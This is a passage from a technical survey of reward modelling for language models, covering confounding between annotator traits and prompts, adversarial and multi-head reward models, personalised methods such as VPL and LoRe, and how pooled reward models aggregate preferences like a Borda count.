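Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat reward modelling as a causal inference problem. A reward model has to predict how an annotator would have judged a prompt and a pair of responses they never saw, much as a medical researcher has to estimate how a patient would have fared on a different drug. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses the same causal vocabulary, with the response pair as the treatment and the annotator's choice as the outcome.

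Let L(x, y, y′) be the label an annotator would give if shown prompt x with responses y and y′, and let capital letters X, Y and Y′ stand for what the annotator actually saw. Without any information about the annotator, learning from the recorded choices requires two conditions:

- Unconfoundedness: L(x, y, y′) ⫫ (X, Y, Y′). Knowing what someone was shown tells you nothing about how they would judge any particular pair.
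- Overlap: P(X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′) > 0. Every relevant prompt and pair had some chance of appearing in the data.

The medical example violates the first condition, since a person who saw a niche question is more likely to be an expert and so to like technical answers. Now let C be the annotator's aim or group. Conditioning on it changes both conditions:

- Unconfoundedness given C: L(x, y, y′) ⫫ (X, Y, Y′) | C.
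- Overlap given C: P(X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′ | C = c) > 0 for every c.

Unconfoundedness now holds in the example, because among experts the type of question says nothing about taste. But overlap has become more demanding, since each group must have had some chance of judging everything. At ρ = 1.0 it fails completely. Two quite different accounts of people's preferences then fit the data equally well:

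| Who judges what | If taste depends on the person | If taste depends on the question | In the data at ρ = 1.0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, niche questions | 73% technical | 73% technical | Yes |
| Lay people, everyday questions | 27% technical | 27% technical | Yes |
| Experts, everyday questions | 73% technical | 27% technical | No |
| Lay people, niche questions | 27% technical | 73% technical | No |

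The accounts differ only in the last two rows, which nobody observed. A developer who knows every annotator's group still can't tell which account is right, no matter how many comparisons there are.

No two free conversations contain exactly the same text, so in practice overlap has to hold for kinds of prompts and responses, and the network has to generalise within each kind. The developer also has to choose C, and a choice that helps meet one condition can make another harder to meet. A broad category such as age may miss the trait that matters, such as medical training, and so leave the confounding in place. Using each annotator's identity as C captures all of their stable traits, but one person judges only a handful of topics, so overlap is very unlikely to hold without assumptions about what people have in common.

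Assigning prompts at random removes the confounding, even when C is unknown. Each group then judges every kind of question in proportion to the group's size, so P(c | x, y, y′) = P(c) and the two sums above are equal. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that people's preferences still differ. The row with ρ = 0.5 in the table of learned gaps shows this case. The pooled model no longer ties technical answers to niche questions, but its gap of zero matches neither group.

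### How easily does text reveal the annotator?

Real datasets lie between these extremes. Kirk and colleagues grouped the opening prompts in PRISM into 22 topics and tested whether participants' traits predicted their choice of topic. After they accounted for the type of conversation people had been asked to have, 11% of the coefficients were significant at a threshold where chance would produce about 1%. For example, older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people, and participants from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did.

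The separation was far from complete, however. Among small clusters of very similar prompts, 84% had authors at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would produce. One cluster of people asking whether God exists contained seven religious and seven irreligious participants. People's preferences still differed when the researchers compared such near-identical prompts, so different topics can't explain all the disagreement in PRISM. These results suggest that different groups' prompts overlap, but they cover only the traits that PRISM recorded. Two groups may also ask about the same topic in different ways.

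Language models can pick up that sort of difference. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets for testing language understanding, in which crowdworkers had written the questions or sentences. A few workers wrote most of the examples. Adding the writer's ID to the input of BERT, a language model, raised its accuracy by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, though one of the three gains could have been chance.

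Even without IDs, BERT could also often recognise a prolific writer from the text. One person had written 24% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and BERT identified that person's examples with an F1 score of 0.8 (F1 reflects both missed examples and false alarms, and 1 is perfect).

Geva and colleagues then tested models on examples by people who had written none of the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. The new writers might have written harder examples. To check, the researchers moved 10–30% of each of the most prolific writers' examples into the training set, keeping its size constant. On two of the three datasets, accuracy on the rest of that person's examples quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, so those examples weren't inherently hard. On the third, MNLI, accuracy changed only marginally, which suggests that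 difficulty explained most of the variation there.

These workers wrote both the text and the intended answer, so their habits could reveal the answer directly. Annotators of preference data usually write at most the prompt, but the same leak can still occur, since a prompt that reveals who wrote it also reveals something about that person's likely choice. This risk is also a reason to test reward models on annotators who did not contribute to the training data, as Geva and colleagues recommend for their task.

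### Helpful and harmless aims in HH-RLHF

In HH-RLHF the two sources of variation can't be separated at all, because workers judged ordinary requests only for helpfulness and provocations only for harmlessness. Here C is the worker's aim, which came from Anthropic's instructions, not the worker's own values. A pooled model can do well on this data by recognising the type of prompt and applying the aim that usually goes with it. It would learn little about how to identify the most helpful answer to a provocation or the least harmful answer to an ordinary request.

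Kobalczyk and van der Schaar made this into an experiment. They let ρ be the probability that the annotator's aim matches the type of prompt, so that ρ = 1.0 reproduces the complete separation in the original data and ρ = 0.5 makes aim and prompt type unrelated. The original workers judged each prompt under one aim only, so lower values of ρ require labels that the public dataset lacks. The experiment therefore tests confounding of a known, artificial strength. All three reward models receive the annotator's aim, but they use it differently:

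- The base model takes the aim as an additional input and computes a reward r(x, y, c).
- The multi-head model computes shared features f(x, y) from the text alone, then passes them to a separate final layer, or head, for each aim. The reward is h_c(f(x, y)).
- The adversarial model has the same heads, plus a second network, the adversary, that tries to guess the aim from the shared features. Training pushes the features to make that guess fail.

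A model with the aim among its inputs can still be confounded. When ρ is close to 1, the type of prompt gives the base model nearly all the information that the aim does, so the network can largely ignore the aim and perform almost as well. Separate heads force the model to use the aim, but each head still trains mostly on one type of prompt. The helpfulness head can learn rules that work only for ordinary requests, because the shared features still encode the type of prompt.

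The adversarial model tries to take that information out of the features. Its objective is

− Σ log σ(h_c(f(x, y⁺)) − h_c(f(x, y⁻))) + λ · Σ log q(c | f)

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, computed with the head for the aim under which each comparison was made. In the second term, q(c | f) is the probability that the adversary assigns to the correct aim given the features. The adversary is trained to maximize this term. The shared features are trained to reduce both terms, and the heads to reduce the first. The number λ sets how much predictive accuracy the model may lose to hide the aim. If the adversary can do no better than guess from how common each aim is, the features satisfy f ⫫ C, the group-independence requirement that MMD penalties also encourage.

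The aim is not an input to the features, so any information they contain about it comes from the text. At ρ = 0.9, an adversary that can recognise the type of prompt predicts the aim correctly 90% of the time, so the features have to lose most of what distinguishes a request from a provocation. At ρ = 0.5, the features contain no information about the aim that would need to be removed.

With ρ = 1.0, all three models stayed below 55% accuracy on mismatched prompts, where guessing would give 50%. The adversarial model was the worst, at 53.5%, compared with 54.9% for the base model. These results are expected when overlap fails. If people with one aim have never judged a type of prompt, no architecture can recover how they would judge it, and hiding the aim does not supply the missing comparisons.

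When ρ was lower, the training data included some mismatched comparisons that the models could learn from. The adversarial model was the most robust of the three when confounding was strong but incomplete, so its advantage depends on some overlap. The test was also favourable, with two known aims and the correct aim recorded for every comparison. Real groups of annotators have less clear boundaries, and the trait that divides them may not be in the data.

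### Invariant features, conditional rewards

The adversarial model is both invariant and conditional because it removes the annotator's aim from the shared text features but keeps it in the reward heads, so the final score still depends on who is judging. In the medical example with ρ = 0.9, the shared features would encode whether an answer is technical but not whether the question is niche. The experts' head would learn a weight of +1 on technical language and the lay people's head a weight of −1. With the lay people's head, the parent with the niche question would get a plain answer.

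So a reward model can ignore annotators in some parts and condition on them in others. A developer can ask which parts of the text should mean the same to every reader, and which judgements about that text should vary. Other architectures also give the model information about the annotator, but that alone doesn't stop the shared features from learning which annotators tend to ask which questions.

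This division assumes that the reward doesn't depend on the features that reveal the aim. If everyone really preferred technical answers for niche questions and plain answers for everyday ones, a model that can't tell the two kinds of question apart couldn't learn that preference.

### What else might the adversary remove?

Suppose experts ask about cases where drug interactions matter, so 60% of the answers they compare mention interactions, while only 5% of the answers lay people compare do. If the groups are the same size, this feature alone lets an adversary identify the group correctly 77.5% of the time, so a strong penalty pushes the model to delete it. But experts may care about it a great deal. If mentioning interactions adds 2 to an answer's reward for experts, they choose the answer that does so 88% of the time when the answers are otherwise equal. Without the feature, the experts'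 head can only give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. The lay people's head loses much less, since the feature rarely comes up in their comparisons.

Researchers who estimate the effects of medical treatments have studied the same problem. Their networks often have shared patient features and one head for each treatment, with a penalty that makes the features look alike in treated and untreated patients. This design closely resembles the adversarial reward model, with treatments in place of annotator groups and patients in place of texts. Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation*, showed that such a network can safely drop noise and anything that affects only who gets which treatment. If it drops information that affects both the treatment and the outcome, it averages over people whom the treatment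 affects differently, and its estimates can remain biased even with unlimited data.

A reward model can safely lose a turn of phrase that reveals the annotator's group but doesn't affect anyone's choice. Losing the mention of drug interactions would be a problem, because it is more common in what experts judge and also affects what they choose. The adversary can't distinguish the two cases because it only tests whether a feature predicts the group.

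*Orthogonal Representation Learning for Estimating Causal Quantities* (2025) states the hidden assumption that the penalty works well only if the cases one group rarely encounters are also cases where the difference between the heads varies little. There is little reason to expect this of experts and lay people, whose preferences may differ most on the questions that only experts ask. The paper also notes that a very strong penalty can reduce the features to a constant, which is useless for prediction. Neither work tested reward models, so they show how the adversary can do damage but not how often it does.

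One protection is to require the network to reconstruct its input from its features, as Yang and colleagues do in their reward model to prevent degenerate features. But if the shared features alone could reproduce the whole text, they would also reproduce every clue to the annotator's group, so full reconstruction would defeat the adversary.

Another option is to leave the features alone and give more weight to rare combinations of annotator group and prompt type. In the medical example with ρ = 0.9, a developer could count each lay person's comparison on a niche question nine times as heavily as an expert's. The pooled gap on niche questions then falls from 0.78 to zero, as under random assignment. However, the estimates become noisier, because 10,000 comparisons weighted this way carry about as much information as 3,600 weighted equally. The method doesn't work at ρ = 1.0, where there are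 no rare comparisons to weight.

Checking whether the adversary has done damage is hard. If it lowers the accuracy of the experts' head on niche questions, it may have removed something that experts value, or it may have removed a shortcut that worked only because experts ask niche questions. Testing the head on everyday questions that experts have judged would help to tell these apart, but this again requires mismatched comparisons, at least for testing.

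### What would random assignment settle?

The most direct way to get mismatched comparisons is to decide at random who judges what. In the example with two competing accounts, the developer would give some everyday questions to experts. Suppose 21 experts each judge one such pair. If taste depends on the person, most should choose the technical answer, and if it depends on the question, most should choose the plain one. The majority would point to the wrong account only about 1% of the time. A real reward model would need far more data because it has to learn many such patterns at once and most differences will be smaller. Still, the developer can use even a modest number of randomly assigned comparisons to tell apart accounts that millions of self-selected ones can't distinguish.

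Randomisation also balances unrecorded traits, which conditioning can't do. It has to cover responses as well as prompts, because Frauen and colleagues note that some responses are more likely than others to reach annotators. For data already collected, they suggest sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to overturn a conclusion. They present this as a research opportunity, not an established method for preference data.

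When C is an aim, the developer can assign it at random. For instance, Anthropic could have asked some workers to pick the more helpful reply to a provocation. A developer can't randomly assign traits like medical training, so for those it can vary only the prompts and responses.

Some existing data come close to such a design. In PluriHarms, and on the Community Alignment prompts that Zhang and colleagues gave to several people, the people who disagreed had judged the same prompts, so different prompts can't explain their disagreements. The median annotator in Community Alignment completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, so each person could judge a mix of assigned prompts and ones they choose themselves.

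A mix of assigned prompts and prompts that annotators write themselves would be useful, because annotators may have no real preference between the answers to an assigned prompt. For example, a lay person can choose between two answers about a rare drug interaction, but may not really prefer either. Community Alignment contains both prompts that participants wrote and prompts prepared in advance. *PLURAL* (2026), another dataset about values in different countries, used only the participants' own prompts when comparing the two datasets. Participants had been told to talk about something that was important to them or represented their values, and the prepared prompts might not have drawn out those values as clearly.

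Random assignment can show whether two groups would still choose differently if they judged the same things. It can't distinguish careless answers from considered ones, or different interpretations of "helpful" from different preferences. If the groups still differ, and the difference also survives the tests for rater error, the developer has a reason to keep separate reward heads for the groups. If the difference disappears, it came from the prompts, and separate heads would only reflect which prompts each group happened to ask.

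## How do reward models condition on who the annotator is?

A reward model can condition on the annotator by using separate reward heads, inferring a vector that summarises a person's past choices, taking those choices directly as input, or mixing a few shared rewards in proportions specific to that person. All these designs require records of which choices came from the same person or group, but they differ in how much data each person must provide and in how they handle someone new.

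| What represents the annotator | Needed from each person | For someone new |
|---|---|---|
| A group label | Group membership | Use the group's head |
| A personal head | Many labelled pairs | Train a new head |
| A vector from an encoder | A few labelled pairs | Run the encoder |
| Weights on shared rewards | A few labelled pairs | Fit the weights, keep the rest fixed |
| Past choices in the model's input | A few labelled pairs | Add them to the input |
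| Written criteria | Past choices, plus stated wishes if available | Write criteria, borrow scores from similar people |

### One head per person or per group

Several of these ideas come from text classification tasks such as hate speech detection, where annotators also disagree. *Architectural Sweet Spots for Modeling Human Label Variation* (Heinisch, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2023) places the designs on a continuum from a single model trained on majority labels to a separate model for each annotator, where one annotator's labels don't affect the predictions for another.

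The multi-annotator model that Davani and colleagues published in 2022 has shared text features and a separate head for each annotator. The multi-head model tested on HH-RLHF is similar but has one head per aim. In a reward model with one head per annotator, annotator u's score for response y to prompt x would be h_u(f(x, y)), where f computes the shared features and h_u is u's head. Training on a comparison by u changes f and h_u, but not the other annotators' heads.

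A personal head, which is trained on one annotator's choices, can easily learn noise. A linear head has one weight per feature, and 4,096 features is common in current models, while the median PRISM annotator made 19 comparisons. Some setting of the weights will almost always reproduce all 19 choices, even if the annotator chose at random.

Jury learning (Gordon et al., 2022) gives each annotator a learned vector instead of a separate output head. One network combines this vector with the text's features to predict that person's label. Because all annotators share the network, people who label alike can end up with similar vectors, and one person's labels then help to predict another's. The user selects a "jury" of annotators and combines their predicted labels, and so decides after training whose judgement counts.

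*You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds a second vector, which averages over the labels that a person gave to other texts. This makes sense for hate speech, where someone who often answers "hateful" is probably strict. It would not work for preference pairs, because the label is only "first" or "second", and the average would show little more than a habit of favouring one position. A reward model has to use the content of the responses the person chose. Deng and colleagues also point out that mistaken labels are hard to tell from subjective ones, and a personal head or vector will fit both.

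Group labels need much less information about each person. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, predict whether a social media post is toxic from the text, the annotator's group a and the group t that the post targets. With four groups of each kind, a head for every combination would require 16 heads, some with very little data. Their model has four heads for annotator groups and four for target groups, and adds the outputs of the two that apply:

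score = g_a(v) + g_t(v), where v = h(x) + W_a e_a + W_t e_t

Here h(x) contains the text's features, e_a and e_t are learned vectors for the two groups, and W_a and W_t are learned matrices. Each label updates the shared text encoder and the group-specific parameters for its own two groups, but not those for other groups.

After training, a developer chooses weights π(a, t) that set how much each annotator group counts when a post targets group t. Gupta and colleagues give all the weight to annotators from the targeted group, but a developer can change the weights without retraining, for example to count every group equally. The model can therefore represent a disagreement without fixing whose view should prevail.

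One version of the model is trained on a single consolidated label per group, and another on every individual label. The second version can learn that a group is split 60/40, but it still makes the same prediction for every member. As with the pooled model, the split could mean that the group contains two camps with different preferences or that many members clicked carelessly. Averaging over members limits any one careless person's influence, but a habit that the whole group shares, such as the one the faulty labelling page produced earlier, would still look like the group's taste.

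The design would also work differently in a reward model. If the heads are linear and the same groups apply to both responses, the terms with e_a and e_t add the same amount to both scores and cancel, just as a rater's offset does. Only the heads could then change which of two responses a group prefers, although those terms can make a group stricter about toxicity in general.

### A vector inferred from past choices

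Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, attribute disagreement to hidden context, meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive. Their method, Variational Preference Learning (VPL), tries to recover that context from the choices themselves:

1. A language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers.
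2. An encoder reads several of one annotator's pairs, including which response the person chose. It outputs a mean and a variance for each component of a vector z, which define a normal distribution q(z | D_u), where D_u is the set of pairs.
3. The method draws one z from this distribution.
4. A second network, the decoder, takes z and the embedding of a new response and computes the reward r(x, y, z).

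Training maximises the average over annotators and their pairs of

log σ(r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z)) − λ · KL(q(z | D_u) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term is the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood with a personal reward. The second penalizes the person's distribution for differing from N(0, I), a standard normal distribution that is the same for everyone. Training therefore favors moving a person's distribution away from N(0, I) only if this improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. With λ = 1, the objective is a lower bound on the log-probability of the choices, which is impractical to compute exactly because it requires averaging over every possible z.

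For someone new, the encoder reads a few labelled pairs and no weights change. Poddar and colleagues imagine people answering between two and eight survey questions, and VPL can pick the questions whose answers should be most informative about z. In one of their datasets, two simulated people agree on the best and worst of four kinds of pet but disagree about the middle two, so only a question comparing the middle two can identify who is answering.

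A reward model that conditions on the annotator can produce rewards on very different scales for different people. If someone's choices are perfectly consistent, multiplying their rewards by a larger number always improves the fit, so the choices don't determine the scale. People with larger rewards could then dominate when a developer trains one system to serve everybody. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues replaced each reward with the average probability that the person would prefer that outcome to others in the data. This keeps everyone's rewards between 0 and 1.

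### What happens if the model ignores z?

The decoder can ignore z. If it does, the encoder does best by assigning every annotator the distribution N(0, I), which brings the penalty to zero without making any prediction worse. The loss then reduces to the pooled loss, and the model gives the same scores for every annotator even though it still has an input for the annotator.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL often fails in this way, a problem called posterior collapse. They suggest two reasons. Noisy choices between complex texts are hard to compress into one vector, so the decoder learns to ignore it. The decoder also sees the full prompt and response, which may be enough to predict most choices.

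One test for collapse swaps the chosen and rejected responses in all of a person's pairs, creating a fictitious annotator with opposite choices. With Llama-3.2-3B, the mean of z changed sign after the swap and its variance stayed the same. With Llama-3.1-8B, neither the mean nor the variance changed, so the encoder's output no longer depended on what the person had chosen.

Kim and Kim turn the test into an additional loss:

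½ · (1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η · ½ · (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))

Here μ is the mean of z, ℓ is the logarithm of its variance, μ′ and ℓ′ are the same quantities after the swap, and η balances the two terms. The loss is zero when the two means point in opposite directions and the two log-variances point in the same direction. The decoder also relies less on z when the signal about a person is weak.

The swap loss makes z depend on an annotator's choices, but it can't ensure that those choices reflect real preferences. If someone clicks at random, swapping their labels produces another set of random choices, and the loss still pushes the two encodings apart. The encoder can nevertheless place both near the origin, because the loss uses cosine similarity, which ignores vector length.

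VPL's penalty gives some protection against noise. Poddar and colleagues randomly flipped some of the labels used to describe each person at test time. With half of them flipped, the labels contained no information about the person, and VPL predicted about as well as a pooled model. However, the users in their language experiments were simulated and followed fixed criteria. If some of the training annotators had clicked at random, the objective would have rewarded an encoder that identified them and a decoder that predicted reward gaps near zero for them, so z could have represented carelessness as if it were a taste.

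### Shared rewards in personal proportions

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, assume that many people's tastes are mixtures of a few shared ones. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, write LoRe's reward for annotator u as

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

The embedding e(x, y) has 4,096 numbers and comes from an existing reward model that stays fixed. Each of the K columns of the matrix V is a direction in the embedding space, so multiplying the embedding by V gives a response K scores. The K weights in w_u determine how much each score counts for this annotator. In LoRe, these weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

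LoRe fits V and everyone's weights together. It minimises the sum of each person's average loss, so everyone counts equally, unlike in the standard pooled loss. For a new person, it keeps V fixed and fits only their weights. Bose and colleagues choose K between 2 and 50, so LoRe has to estimate at most 49 free numbers from a newcomer's choices, instead of 4,096.

Return to the student who writes, "I failed my exam and feel awful." Suppose that K = 2, and that one direction scores practical information and the other comfort. Explaining how to register for a resit scores (2, 0), comforting the student scores (0, 2), and the explanation with a sympathetic sentence added scores (2, 1). Three annotators have these weights and rewards:

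| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on information | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Weight on comfort | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Reward: explanation | 1.6 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Reward: comfort | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Reward: explanation with sympathy | 1.8 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Chance of choosing explanation over comfort | 77% | 27% | 88% |
| Chance of choosing the version with sympathy over the plain explanation | 55% | 68% | 50% |

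The directions are the same for all three, and two numbers per person are enough to reverse the ranking of explanation and comfort between Ana and Ben. Real directions don't have to correspond to qualities anyone could name. Eldagla and colleagues show that when weights can take any sign, mixing the columns of V and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves everyone's reward unchanged.

Now suppose Cleo finds sympathy from a machine irritating, so Cleo's true reward is information minus comfort. The true chance that Cleo chooses the version with sympathy is 27%. LoRe can't give comfort a negative weight, so its closest fit is a weight of 1 on information and 0 on comfort, which represents Cleo as indifferent to sympathy.

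The restriction is clearest with a single direction. If two responses differ by d along it, two annotators with weights w₁ and w₂ have reward gaps of w₁d and w₂d. When neither weight is negative, the gaps can't have opposite signs, so the model can't represent two people with opposite preferences. In LoRe, everyone's weight would have to be 1, which is the same as the pooled model.

A reward model can represent opposing preferences by either allowing negative weights or including the opposite direction. Eldagla and colleagues point out that weights of either sign on a direction v produce the same set of rewards as non-negative weights on v and −v. In the earlier example about bluntness, the majority could put all its weight on v and the minority on −v. Similarly, a third direction that penalises comfort would let LoRe represent Cleo's dislike.

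A LoRe reward is a weighted average of the K scores, so a response that scores higher than another in every direction gets the higher reward for every annotator. This protects judgements that everyone shares, because random clicking cannot lead the model to predict that an annotator prefers a garbled answer. It also means that the model can represent a dissenter's preference only if V already contains a direction in which the dissenter's preferred response scores higher.

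LoRe can still fit random choices as if they were preferences where the directions disagree. Suppose a new annotator compares ten pairs, each with an explanation and a comforting reply, and chooses the more informative response seven times. The best weight on information is 0.71. Someone who clicks at random will favour one side by at least seven to three about 34% of the time, so LoRe would often assign them a clear leaning too.

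In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) object that LoRe estimates each person's weights in isolation and treats them as certain. Their method combines shared rewards with an encoder like VPL's. The encoder turns each of a person's past comparisons into a normal distribution and multiplies these into one distribution for that person. The person's weights depend on how close this distribution is to K learned reference distributions, one per shared reward. Computing a new person's weights takes only one pass through the encoder.

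During training, the method also shrinks the reward gap when the shared rewards disagree about a pair:

adjusted gap = m / √(1 + πs²/8)

Here m is the weighted mean of the gaps under the separate rewards, and s² is their weighted variance. The two gaps between the explanation and the comforting reply are +2 and −2. With Ana's weights, m is 1.2 and s² is 2.56, so the adjusted gap is 0.85. This lowers the predicted chance of choosing the explanation from 77% to 70%.

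That adjustment depends on how a person's weights are spread, not directly on how much evidence supports them. Someone who has consistently valued information and comfort equally over a hundred comparisons gets the same adjustment as someone whose weights are equal after two. The person's distribution also narrows with every comparison, even one that contradicts the others, so a long record of random clicks can look like strong evidence of balanced preferences.

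### Past choices as input

In the design that Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) propose in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, nothing about the person is stored in the model's weights. A transformer receives the past choices along with the new pair. In the simplified transformer that they analyse, the predicted probability of choosing the first response is

σ((1/N) · Σ s_i · d_iᵀ U d)

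For each of the N past pairs in the sum, d_i is the difference between the two responses' features, and s_i is +1 or −1 depending on which response the person chose. The vector d is the same difference for the new pair. The expression d_iᵀUd measures how closely the new pair resembles an old one, so each past choice counts in favor of the new response that resembles the one the person picked. Training on many people's choices sets the matrix U, which then stays fixed.

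If an annotator clicks at random, their votes cancel out over a long history, which brings the prediction close to 50%. In a short history the votes may not cancel out, and the imbalance looks like a preference. This formula doesn't fall back on what most people prefer in either case.

Sun and colleagues prove that such a model can stay wrong about some new people no matter how many choices they provide. Suppose the past pairs all differ by one unit of a single quality, and U is right for people whose reward gap is 1. Their average vote is 0.46, while the average vote of someone with a gap of 3 is 0.91. Because 0.91 is only about twice 0.46, the model estimates that person's gap as 1.96 and predicts an 88% chance of a choice whose true probability is 95%. When two qualities conflict, underestimating the stronger taste can reverse the predicted choice.

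One paper concludes that binary choices are not enough and adds response time as a second signal, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. But its proof covers only a single-layer transformer with a simplified form of attention. Choices do reveal the strength of a preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if someone chooses one response over another 95% of the time, the reward gap between them is about 3. The lasting error comes from applying the same fixed linear correction to everyone. LoRe avoids this error by fitting a new annotator's weights by maximum likelihood, provided its directions are adequate. Response time may still help when there are few choices, although for long responses it would partly measure reading speed.

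### Past choices turned into written criteria

*P-GenRM*, from Alibaba (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), has a language model read the new prompt, a sample of the person's past choices and any preferences the person has stated. The model then writes a short persona for the situation and a list of weighted criteria, and scores each response against them. Because the criteria depend on the prompt, the model can favor brief answers when a person is driving and expressive ones when the same person is chatting casually.

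Training has three stages. The model first imitates evaluations that another language model wrote and the researchers filtered for quality. It then learns by reinforcement, with one reward for scoring the chosen response above the rejected one and another for criteria that cover the person's stated preferences, as judged by a separate language model. In the last stage, the share of difficult pairs gradually increases, and the model is rewarded only for ranking pairs correctly.

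At test time, P-GenRM writes several sets of criteria for the same person and averages the resulting scores. It also finds people with similar written preferences, scores the responses as if for each of them, and adds the average of those scores. This helps people who have made few choices. The two averages have equal weight, so a person's own choices don't count for more as their history grows.

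Written criteria are easier to check than a vector because the annotator can read them and say whether they are right. But they may also make noise more convincing, since a language model can write a plausible persona for someone who clicked at random. Generating the persona several times reduces variation in the writing but doesn't correct the errors in the choices. Using scores from similar people doesn't solve this either, because the invented persona determines who counts as similar.

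### Between one reward for everyone and one reward each

Partial pooling is a compromise between a single reward for everyone and a separate reward for each person. It gives each annotator the shared weights plus a personal deviation, and penalises large deviations:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u, with a penalty that grows with the size of δ_u

Eldagla and colleagues' method splits each person's weights into shared weights and a personal deviation, and penalizes the deviation. A very strong penalty forces every deviation to zero, so everyone has the same reward. With no penalty, each person's weights depend only on their own choices. With a moderate penalty, a person's weights move away from the shared weights as their choices provide evidence for the difference. Raj's shrinkage applies the same principle to how raters use a scale, but in Eldagla and colleagues' method the personal term can change which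 response ranks higher.

In the bluntness example, the pooled gap is 0.57 in favour of the blunter response. For an annotator who chooses that response only 30% of the time, the gap estimated from their choices alone would be −0.85. With a penalty of ½λδ² and λ = 1, a newcomer starts with the shared reward, so the estimate for this annotator is 0.57 before any comparisons. It falls to −0.41 after 10 comparisons, −0.59 after 20 and −0.78 after 100.

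LoRe does only part of what partial pooling does, because it shares directions across annotators but doesn't pull their weights towards a common value. VPL's penalty has a similar effect to partial pooling, because it pulls every annotator's latent variable z towards the same centre.

Partial pooling protects against a misleading run of choices in a short record, but not against persistent carelessness. If an annotator who clicks at random splits 20 comparisons evenly, the estimated gap falls from 0.57 to about 0.10, and the model again treats carelessness as a lack of preference.

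A stronger penalty filters out more noise, but the model then needs more comparisons to learn an annotator's unusual preferences. With λ = 10, the annotator who dislikes bluntness would need to make about 29 comparisons before the model ranked the gentler response first, ten more than the median PRISM annotator made.

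## What can be recovered when annotators are anonymous?

Many datasets don't record which choices came from the same person or group. The annotator's identity is then hidden context, and a reward model trained on the data can't account for it even if the developer wants it to. The developer can recover only how the votes split on each pair, or across similar pairs if each had a single judge.

### What a pooled reward model ranks by

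Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how a pooled reward model ranks responses when the people behind the labels want different things. It ranks them by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. For n possible responses to a prompt, the Borda count of y is

B(y) = (1/n) · Σ P(y preferred to y′)

The sum runs over all n responses, with y counted as tying with itself, and P is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y. The result assumes unlimited data with every pair equally likely, a model that can give each response any score, and a penalty on large scores that makes the best solution unique. One response then gets a higher reward than another exactly when its Borda count is higher. This is because the best fit, apart from the effect of the penalty, matches each response's predicted average win rate to the observed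 one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate.

This is majority rule when there are two responses, but it can overrule the majority when there are three. For example, 60% of annotators might rank the responses A, B, C while the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 0.63 |
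| C | 40% | 0% | | 0.30 |

A beats each of the others head to head, but B has the highest Borda count. If the penalty is negligible, the pooled model scores B about 0.31 above A, and tuning with τ = 0.1 multiplies the odds of B over A by about 21. Without C in the data, the model would put A ahead by 0.41. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that reward modelling inherits from Borda count. Annotators can also gain by lying. If A's supporters said they preferred C to B, B's count would fall to 0.43 and A would come first.

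*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that the ranking depends on how often each response appears in the comparisons. In the example, if A and B are equally common, B leads only when C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. More labels don't remove this dependence. To see how often it matters, the researchers estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 opinion survey questions. Sampling the answer options differently could change the Borda ranking on 306 questions and the top answer on 136. But survey questions have a few fixed answers, while a language model can produce endless responses, most of which annotators never compare. So for a real reward model, the theorem describes what the training loss favours, not the exact ranking that the network learns.

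### An average that choices don't reveal

Suppose 80% of people gain 1 from response A and nothing from B, while 20% gain 10 from B and nothing from A. The average utility is 0.8 for A and 2.0 for B. If everyone chooses the response that benefits them, A wins by 80 to 20 and the pooled model scores A higher by log 4 ≈ 1.39. With Bradley–Terry noise, the majority would pick A only 73% of the time, but A would still get 58% of all votes.

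Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example of a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The reward model learns to score answers higher when they omit the grant. Omitting it helps most users slightly but harms the students who need the money.

The case for B assumes that utilities are comparable between people, so that a gain of 10 for one person is ten times as large as a gain of 1 for another. If the minority's gain were only 3 on a common scale, B's average would be 0.6 and A would be better, even though everyone would make the same choices. B is better only if the gain exceeds 4. Bradley–Terry rewards don't establish a common scale, because a larger reward gap shows that a person chooses more consistently, not that they care more. Someone may choose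 British spelling every time and hardly mind getting American.

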